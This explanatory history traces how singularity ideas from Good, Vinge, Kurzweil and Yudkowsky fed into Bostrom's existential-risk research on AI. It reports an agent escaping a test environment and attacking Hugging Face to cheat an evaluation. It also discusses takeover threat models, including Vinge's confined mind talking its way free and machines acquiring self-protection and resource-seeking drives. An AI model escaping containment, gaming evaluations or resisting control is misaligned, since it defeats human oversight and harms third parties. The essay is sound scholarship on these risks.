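# How the Idea of a Technological Singularity Fed into Research on Existential Risk from AI

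## What the singularity, the intelligence explosion and existential risk mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so alien that human affairs cannot go on as before, or that nobody can predict how they will go. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People often discuss the two together because of a third idea, the intelligence explosion, in which machines improve the design of machines, so that capability rises faster and faster. In most accounts, this process ends in superintelligence, an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers have asked whether humanity would survive the arrival of a superintelligent machine.

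### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the course of technology is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and daily life were changing ever faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as before. In this single sentence, Ulam paraphrases the conversation without dating it, leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word, and does not mention thinking machines. Later writers presented the origin as more certain than it is. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2005), for example, printed Ulam's words as von Neumann's own in *The Singularity Is Near*.

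The idea of runaway acceleration is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word its lasting meaning. In a 2001 interview quoted in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. Vinge then wrote an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, described on the web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black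 hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist, writing that realistic stories set more than a century ahead had become impossible unless the author put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

Vinge also distinguished his idea of the singularity from that of von Neumann, who seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

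### Three ideas under one name

By the mid-2000s, people arguing about "the singularity" often meant different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to sort these meanings into three schools in "Three Major Singularity Schools", a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. For each school, he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

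Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's school of thought is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim adds that nobody can predict anything about that future. To predict what a superhuman mind would do, a person would have to be at least as clever, just as they would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to predict its moves.

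The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who used the phrase in 1965, and Yudkowsky also belongs to this school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, the chain would end after about ten improvements in total. If it were 1.1, the chain would grow until it hit physical limits.

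Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That forecast contradicts the event horizon, which rules out forecasts. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace of human engineers.

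The conflict matters for research on risk because, if the strong event-horizon claim were true, nobody could justify a forecast of catastrophe or of bliss. Anyone who studies how a superintelligence might endanger people has to assume that its behaviour is at least partly predictable. Accelerating change on its own does not point to any particular danger, since it applies to biotechnology as much as to AI. Of the three ideas, the intelligence explosion is the most closely tied to worries about AI.

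Yudkowsky advocated one of the three schools he described, but the division does not depend on his essay alone. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) names the same three as the major groupings and credits a 1998 text with noticing them. Sandberg lists nine meanings in all. The others include a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity, and the moment when growth begins to slow, which is nearly the reverse of what most people mean. Another is that progress reaches infinity in finite time, a view that Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find plausible.

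Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. An AI system, or a population of them, makes better AI, which then makes better AI still. This can happen without causing an explosion, as the 0.9 case shows. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop probably comes first, because training a new model takes less time than any other step in the chain, and the chip production loop last, because it requires building factories.

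Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers often call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Takeoffs can be fast or slow. Sandberg also distinguishes local takeoffs, in which one system or small group pulls ahead of everyone else, from global ones, in which the whole economy advances together.

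### Kurzweil's law and forecast

Kurzweil brought a hopeful version of the singularity to a wide public. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases the forecast on a law of the same name, which it applies to both evolution and technology. According to this theory, each stage of development supplies the tools for the next, so speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. A more effective process also attracts more resources, so the rate of growth itself increases. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but then a different method replaces it and growth resumes.

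The best evidence for this comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. The trend had continued through five technologies, the latest being the integrated circuit.

Kurzweil then extends the pattern to technical progress in general, whose pace supposedly doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at its final pace: ten years times 2, plus ten times 4, and so on up to 1,024, comes to 20,460. Counting each decade at its starting pace halves the total. A larger problem is that "progress", unlike computing speed per dollar, has no unit, so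 the general claim has much weaker support than the curve for computers.

Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, gives his forecast as human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. When asked about 2045 on the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil was "sticking with that prediction". In the BBC Science Focus interview *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he thought 2029 was beginning to look conservative.

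Kurzweil calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian", yet in the same chapter he promises that people will live as long as they want and escape the limits of their bodies and brains. His optimism depends on humans merging with machines. He wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control", but did not count this as a disaster, because the new intelligence would derive from human minds and civilisation would remain human. Without the merger, the exponential curve gives no reason to expect a good outcome.

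That hope is part of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. "Singularitarian" usually means someone who believes a singularity is possible and desirable and works to bring it about safely. Kurzweil used the word more loosely, for anyone who has understood the idea and thought about what it means for their own life.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope can be personal, local or global. Its intensity can be terminal or endurable, meaning that people can recover or cope. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently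 and drastically curtail its potential".

An existential catastrophe differs from other enormous catastrophes in being permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, although it would be horrible and would kill many people. If such a regime ruled the whole world forever, humanity would survive, but the loss would be permanent. *Existential risk*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential catastrophe.

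"Potential" is the difficult word in the definition. In 2002 Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if human life went on but humankind could never develop into "posthumanity". The later account in Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
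- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there.
- **Flawed realisation:** it gets there in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** it gets there with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, not the biological species, so people could become something else without that being a catastrophe. Permanently preventing them from doing so might be a catastrophe. A reader who does not want humans to become posthuman can accept that extinction would be terrible and still reject this part of the definition. Phil Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observed that Bostrom had defined existential risk in more than one way, and that a 2008 version of the grid made explicit that the harm must reach across generations.

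Future generations are also the reason Bostrom ranks these risks above all others. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit thought the two wars differed more, because only the second would end a history that might run for another billion years. Bostrom calculated that a population of a billion, sustained for a billion years, would amount to about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of ordinary length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives.

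The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists. Longtermism, the ethical view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, draws on similar reasoning. So do many people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The movement is a main source of money and staff for work on AI risk. But people can reject the calculation and still care about extinction, because it would also kill everyone now alive.

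### A hope or a fear

None of the three singularity ideas implies that the change would be good or bad. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden, Eric Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will "radically change human civilization", without saying whether for better or worse. The outcomes in Vinge's 1993 essay range from human extinction to a golden age. Fisher and Severini therefore separate two disputes that are often conflated: whether AI will transform society at all, and whether the transformation will help or harm. The second question arises only once the first has been answered.

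People still use the word "singularity" in both ways. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and expected the results to be hugely positive, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years, also said that month that we are in the singularity. The occasion was partly an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Altman means a gradual change that begins while daily life looks normal, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is an unmistakable break.

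The idea of a singularity implies an existential risk only with further premises, mainly that the new machines would have goals that conflict with human survival and the power to override people. Existential risk doesn't require a singularity either. Nuclear war and engineered viruses are on Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, and neither needs a superintelligence. A government might also use ordinary AI to make a dictatorship permanent, without an intelligence explosion.

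### The question and the evidence

Research on these dangers is now called AI safety, and it aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system act on the goals and values its makers or users intend. How much of this research comes from the singularity idea, and how much from elsewhere? A few dates show how the idea led to the research.

- **1958:** Ulam publishes the conversation with von Neumann.
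- **1965:** Good describes an intelligence explosion.
- **1983:** Vinge puts "singularity" into print in *Omni*.
- **1993:** Vinge presents the longer essay to a NASA symposium.
- **2002:** Bostrom defines existential risk.
- **2005:** Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, and Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on how such an intellect might arise and threaten humanity.
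- **2023:** The Center for AI Safety issues a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the UN Secretary-General responds within two weeks.

Dates alone cannot show what caused what, so the question needs several kinds of evidence. The published texts, from Good to Bostrom, show which claims later writers adopted and which they dropped. Formal arguments and growth models help to test whether an intelligence explosion follows from its premises, and whether catastrophe follows from an explosion. The records of institutes, forums and conferences show who founded them and for what stated cause. Case histories of AI companies and governments help to separate those that acted on the idea from those that only repeated it. Counts of papers, citations and grants give a sense of scale that a history of famous books lacks. Surveys report how likely AI researchers in general think an intelligence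 explosion is, and most of these researchers never belonged to the singularity or existential-risk communities. Interviews and critical histories add participants' memories and competing accounts of the field's origins. Measurements of AI systems doing AI research bear on whether the cycle of self-improvement that Good imagined has begun.

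## What the published texts show, from Good in 1965 to Bostrom in 2014

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the best-known statement of the intelligence explosion, which fills about one of the paper's 58 pages. Good mostly discussed how groups of brain cells might store what a sentence means, and how a large artificial neural network might do the same. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

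### Good's hope and Good's proviso

That last condition is strange because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so they need its obedience before they know how to secure it. Good didn't return to this problem.

Good's 1965 paper is hopeful on the whole. He began by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had recently estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", and that the human race might become redundant. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century.

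B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good replied that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for this figure, which matters because the intelligence explosion starts only if the step from human level to well above it is short.

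At the crucial sentence, Good cited three of his own works. One of them, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), is much blunter than the 1965 paper. In it he wrote that an "explosion" could lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good had thus described both the danger of extinction and a remedy, choosing the machine's goals, six years before the 1965 paper, which implied both only through the word "docile".

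Alan Turing, who had broken codes with Good during the war, expected something similar. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good did not cite Turing for the idea of an intelligence explosion. The two may well have talked about it, but we can't tell from the texts who had the idea first.

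Later writers often shortened Good's passage. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reproduces the definition and the argument but stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before the condition that the machine be docile. This is an odd omission for an organisation that studies how to keep such a machine under control. In an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention* on Gizmodo, James Barrat calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof". It is hardly a proof, and Good himself lost confidence in a happy outcome. Barrat's book quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

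### Vinge's answer to Good

Vernor Vinge kept the proviso when he quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), alongside Ulam's sentence about von Neumann. He complained that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences, arguing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, though Vinge cited nothing from 1959.

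Vinge widened the idea by suggesting that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He thought that minds able to run such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals.

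Vinge also argued that people could not stay in charge. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, had proposed in 1986 to confine superhuman devices, or bind them with rules, and use only their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make a machine less able than one without them, and competition would favour the dangerous model. He thought a legal ban would fail for much the same reason, because it would only ensure that somebody else built such machines first.

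Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result, but perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to the many ways people treat animals, and suggested that superhuman minds might use human-like ones as components, some only to process signals. He also imagined a golden age with near-immortality, but even that unsettled him, because minds that can merge and copy themselves leave little of the ordinary notion of a self.

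Vinge gave less argument for the danger than his tone suggests. He showed why a superhuman mind might be hard to confine, but not why it would want to harm anyone, and he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens afterwards. He also allowed that the singularity might never occur. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress could stall before closing the gap. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence, for example by letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, would be a safer route than AI, but by the end he was sure only that it would give people more options.

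### Yudkowsky changes his mind about the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's story collection *True Names* from a library and reading on page 47 that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" past which extrapolation breaks down. He thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

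The first result was the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky (1996) announced to a mailing list at the age of 17, in a post headed *Sites*. He summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The version that Papworth (2005) quoted on a blog, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years of work. If machines as clever as people take over the work, their speed doubles after two years, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, at which point speed is infinite. This conclusion holds only if thinking time is the only thing holding research back, and nobody ever has to wait for an experiment or a chip factory.

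The young Yudkowsky insisted, as Vinge had, that people could not comprehend minds above their own. But he had also been sure, as Vinge was not, that these minds, which he called "Powers", would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he thought he had got large parts of the essay wrong. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart "for spare atoms" if efficiency required it.

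Yudkowsky accepted that the Singularity might lead to human extinction, but he still wanted to bring it about. He wrote that his dedication to it hardly depended on whether the chance of a bad outcome was 0% or 90%. He reasoned that humanity was certain to die out eventually, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) then set out the technologies and resources needed to get there and proposed founding an institution for the purpose.

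The idea that the builders would decide the outcome changed the plans. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length proposal, Yudkowsky no longer took for granted that a very intelligent machine would work out the right ethics for itself. Somebody would have to design its goals, and could get them wrong. Good had advised in 1959 that the machines be given the right aim, and the proposal treated this as an engineering problem. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people ask an AI to settle a hard mathematical conjecture, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the people who asked.

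### Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence

At about the same time, Nick Bostrom wrote an early version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* at the London School of Economics (Bostrom, 1997). The paper, published in 1998, outlines the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and that if Moore's law held, hardware would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He expected human-level AIs to help build better AIs. The questions listed in his abstract concern timing and method, not promise or danger.

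The paper gave the field its vocabulary. Bostrom defined superintelligence roughly as people still do, as something that would beat the best human brains at scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, among other things. He did not specify what it would be made of. His *FAQ* post of August 1998 gave nearly the same definition to the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" had to be a machine, and Vinge's "singularity" was an event. "Superintelligence" referred to a kind of mind, so people could use the word without believing anything about when or how suddenly such a mind would arrive.

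### Warnings that did not need a singularity

Other writers had reached a similar fear through different arguments. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter called "Darwin among the Machines". He described machines as a form of life that people were breeding and that was evolving far faster than animals. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he urged his readers, perhaps half in jest, to destroy every machine. His argument did not require machines that design other machines. Turing referred to Butler's satire *Erewhon*, which developed the same idea, when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

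Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made a more sober case in the journal *Science* in 1960. He worried that machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time someone notices a mistake it may be too late to intervene, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is close to what researchers now call alignment, and Wiener drew it from game-playing programs, without invoking a superhuman intellect. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of those programs, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only does what people have told it to do. That reply misses part of the point, since Wiener was worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them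 to.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie came to AI risk from the study of human extinction. *The End of the World* (1996) surveys many ways humanity could die out, including nuclear war, disease, pollution, physics experiments and intelligent machines. Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30%. Much of his pessimism came from the "doomsday argument", which does not involve computers. According to this argument from probability, people should be surprised to find themselves among the very first humans ever to live.

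Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, fits this line less neatly. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of devices atom by atom) and robotics, because the products of all three might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research. But he wrote that his alarm began with a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil and the proofs of Kurzweil's next book. He believed much of what Kurzweil forecast, but thought it would be terrible.

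### The 2002 list of ways to lose the future

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* draws on both lines. Bostrom dates its first version to 2001, a year after Joy's essay and the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. The paper sorts existential risks into four kinds, with names partly borrowed from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A "posthuman" civilisation here means a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities than ours, and an "upload" is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer.

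| Kind | What happens | Examples | Where machine intelligence comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid | A badly programmed superintelligence, fourth in a list of eleven |
| Crunches | People live on but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a static world government | No entry of its own |
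| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises, but a very narrow version of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by a single upload, a repressive global regime | A flawed superintelligence, or a small group that controls the first one |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Evolution away from human values, conquest by aliens | Digital minds that copy themselves and evolve very fast |

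Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, superintelligence, and engineered viruses. In the short paragraph on superintelligence, Bostrom wrote that people might mistakenly give the first one goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, if its intellectual lead is large enough. For example, they might turn a subgoal into a supergoal. A machine told to solve a mathematical problem then turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom referred readers to version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's proposal for further analysis.

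Bostrom gives the flawed superintelligence, one of his shrieks, a single sentence. It takes over and carries out the faulty goals it started with. The outcome is a shriek rather than a bang if anything worth calling posthuman is left. Bostrom thought a small group of human owners could produce much the same result if they chose the goals of the first superintelligence and it became powerful enough to take over the world.

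Bostrom described the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion under the takeover by an upload, where few readers would look for it. In that scenario, one person's uploaded copy becomes far more intelligent than everyone else. He didn't mention the loop in the entries on badly programmed machines. The word "singularity" appears only in the titles of works he cited.

Bostrom's citations show fairly clearly that his entry on AI came from the singularity writers, while the practice of listing ways to go extinct and weighing them against each other had a precedent that owed them little. For superintelligence he cited seven works, none of them by Good: three by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Vinge's 1993 essay, an online debate about Vinge's idea, a book by Kurzweil, and his own 1998 forecast. For extinction in general he relied repeatedly on Leslie, whose book he called excellent, and he noted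 the controversy over Joy.

Bostrom was also less worried about AI in this paper than its later reputation suggests. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but that figure covers all risks combined, and he gave no separate figure for AI. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he counted superintelligence among those to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early could help with other risks, for example by shortening the period in which nanotechnology could make weapons but not yet defences. On this point he was closer to Good's first sentence than to Joy. He dismissed a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence, familiar from films, as extremely improbable.

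A reader could accept the list and still dismiss the singularity. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, came close to doing so in *Our Final Century* (2003), which gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100 without a serious setback. Rees worried mainly about engineered disease and small groups with powerful technology. He also took the risk from superintelligent machines seriously, but he placed Vinge and Kurzweil, who had done most to publicise it, at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

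### Dropping the word and keeping the explosion

In 2008, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume they edited for Oxford University Press, with chapters on supervolcanoes, comets, pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The title reflects Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence might also remove other dangers, but most of the chapter is a warning. Yudkowsky argued that people expect kindness or hatred from a machine because they imagine it would share their motives. An AI might feel neither, and kill people because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Its builders could fail by choosing a bad goal, or by choosing a good one and building a machine that pursues something different.

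Yudkowsky's image of atoms dates from 1998, when he was willing to accept that efficient minds might take humanity apart. Ten years later, he saw the same outcome as a catastrophe to prevent. His belief in an intelligence explosion had hardly changed, but he now thought differently about whether you can infer anything about a mind's goals from its intelligence, and about whether anything could justify humanity's death. He later wrote on his website that everything he had produced up to 2002 was completely obsolete. That includes the 2001 proposal Bostrom had cited.

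He grew wary of the word as well, and on the same site he asks readers to forget "Singularity" and credits Good with the idea. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives Good the credit even more plainly. It begins with Good in 1965 and explains that later authors, meaning Vinge and Kurzweil, have called his explosion the singularity. This simplifies the history. Yudkowsky found the idea in Vinge, by his own account, and in 2007 he had carefully distinguished Good's explosion from Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curves. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, is a more reassuring source than a novelist, but the texts don't show whether that was the motive for crediting him.

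In *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" but kept "intelligence explosion". He quoted Good's passage near the beginning, this time with the proviso about docility, and suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials. He wrote that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", so he would use more precise terms. He gave a chapter to how fast an intelligence explosion might go.

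The book covers several routes to superintelligence, including AI, uploading and biological enhancement, then discusses how quickly one project might pull ahead of the rest and what a superintelligence would want. Much of the second half is about whether people could control the machine by confining it, limiting its abilities or giving it acceptable values, and how they should choose those values. On the choice of values, Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The subject had taken up a single paragraph in 2002 and now filled 15 chapters. Bostrom's advice had also changed, and he now considered solving the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence the most urgent task.

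Bostrom's definition changed too. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition drops the earlier comparison with the best human brains and the list of creativity, wisdom and social skills. Omitting wisdom suits a central claim of the book, that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that people would find worthless. That claim would be harder to defend if a superintelligence were wise by definition, but Bostrom may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

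### What the texts can settle

The published texts are good evidence on some points. Vinge quoted Good's paper, so he had read it. Bostrom used a draft of Yudkowsky's proposal within about a year of its appearance. Bostrom made his argument without the word "singularity" in 2002, 12 years before he explained why he disliked it, so he can't have dropped the word merely because Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller had given it a bad name. Good already feared extinction in 1959, so that fear was not a late correction to an optimistic idea.

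A missing citation is harder to interpret. Bostrom did not cite Good in 2002, but he did cite the essay in which Vinge quoted Good at length, so he very probably knew the argument. Similar wording can also mislead. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if they cannot stop the Singularity, and Bostrom asked in 2014 whether they could arrange the initial conditions so as to survive an intelligence explosion. He may have remembered Vinge's phrase, but it is also an ordinary one that anybody with some physics would use.

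Online texts can also be revised by their authors. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find no copy of "Staring into the Singularity" older than an update from 2000, and noticed that the essay, supposedly from 1996, mentions an institute founded in 2000. Some of the wording is certainly original, because Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the essay's definition of smartness in a reply headed *Re: Singularity-worship* within weeks of publishing the essay. The sum that reaches infinity in four years may also date from 1996, but a blog post from 2005 is too late to show that.

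Citations are also very weak evidence of what persuaded people. Yudkowsky's account of page 47 is the nearest thing here to a recorded conversion, and he wrote it about two years later. Most people who went to work on AI risk left nothing comparable. They may have read Bostrom, watched a film, or known somebody who was already worried. The selection of texts is also biased towards those the field's eventual founders cited, and an engineer who learned caution from Wiener in 1960 would have had no reason to mention Vinge. Historians still dispute whether the writings form one tradition or several separate waves.

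## The argument from intelligence explosion to catastrophe, and the models that test it

Good needed only two sentences to get from a clever machine to an intelligence explosion, and he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Readers can test that reasoning without settling who learned it from whom. The argument that an explosion would end in catastrophe has two stages, and some people accept only the first. Kurzweil, for example, expects machines to surpass people and looks forward to it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, likewise separates an "Explosion thesis" from an "Unfriendliness thesis", and adds a third thesis about inevitability. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

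1. People will build AI of at least human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI far beyond human level.
4. The first project to get there will have such a lead that nobody else can stop its machine.
5. A very intelligent machine can have almost any goal, and its builders will probably fail to give it one that is compatible with human survival.
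6. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and to gather resources.
7. People will have no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

If all seven premises are true, superintelligence will probably cause an existential catastrophe unless someone works out beforehand how to control it. The first three come from the philosopher David Chalmers. The other four condense the reasoning of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) summarizes that reasoning in a similar way before arguing against it.

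### Chalmers's case for an explosion

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for AI to arrive, then decades each for AI+ and AI++, a far more cautious timeline than those of Good, Vinge or Kurzweil.

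Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to manage it faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside the objection that a machine would not really understand anything. This seems right for judging danger, since a plan for a weapon works whether or not its author is conscious.

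The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately also doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

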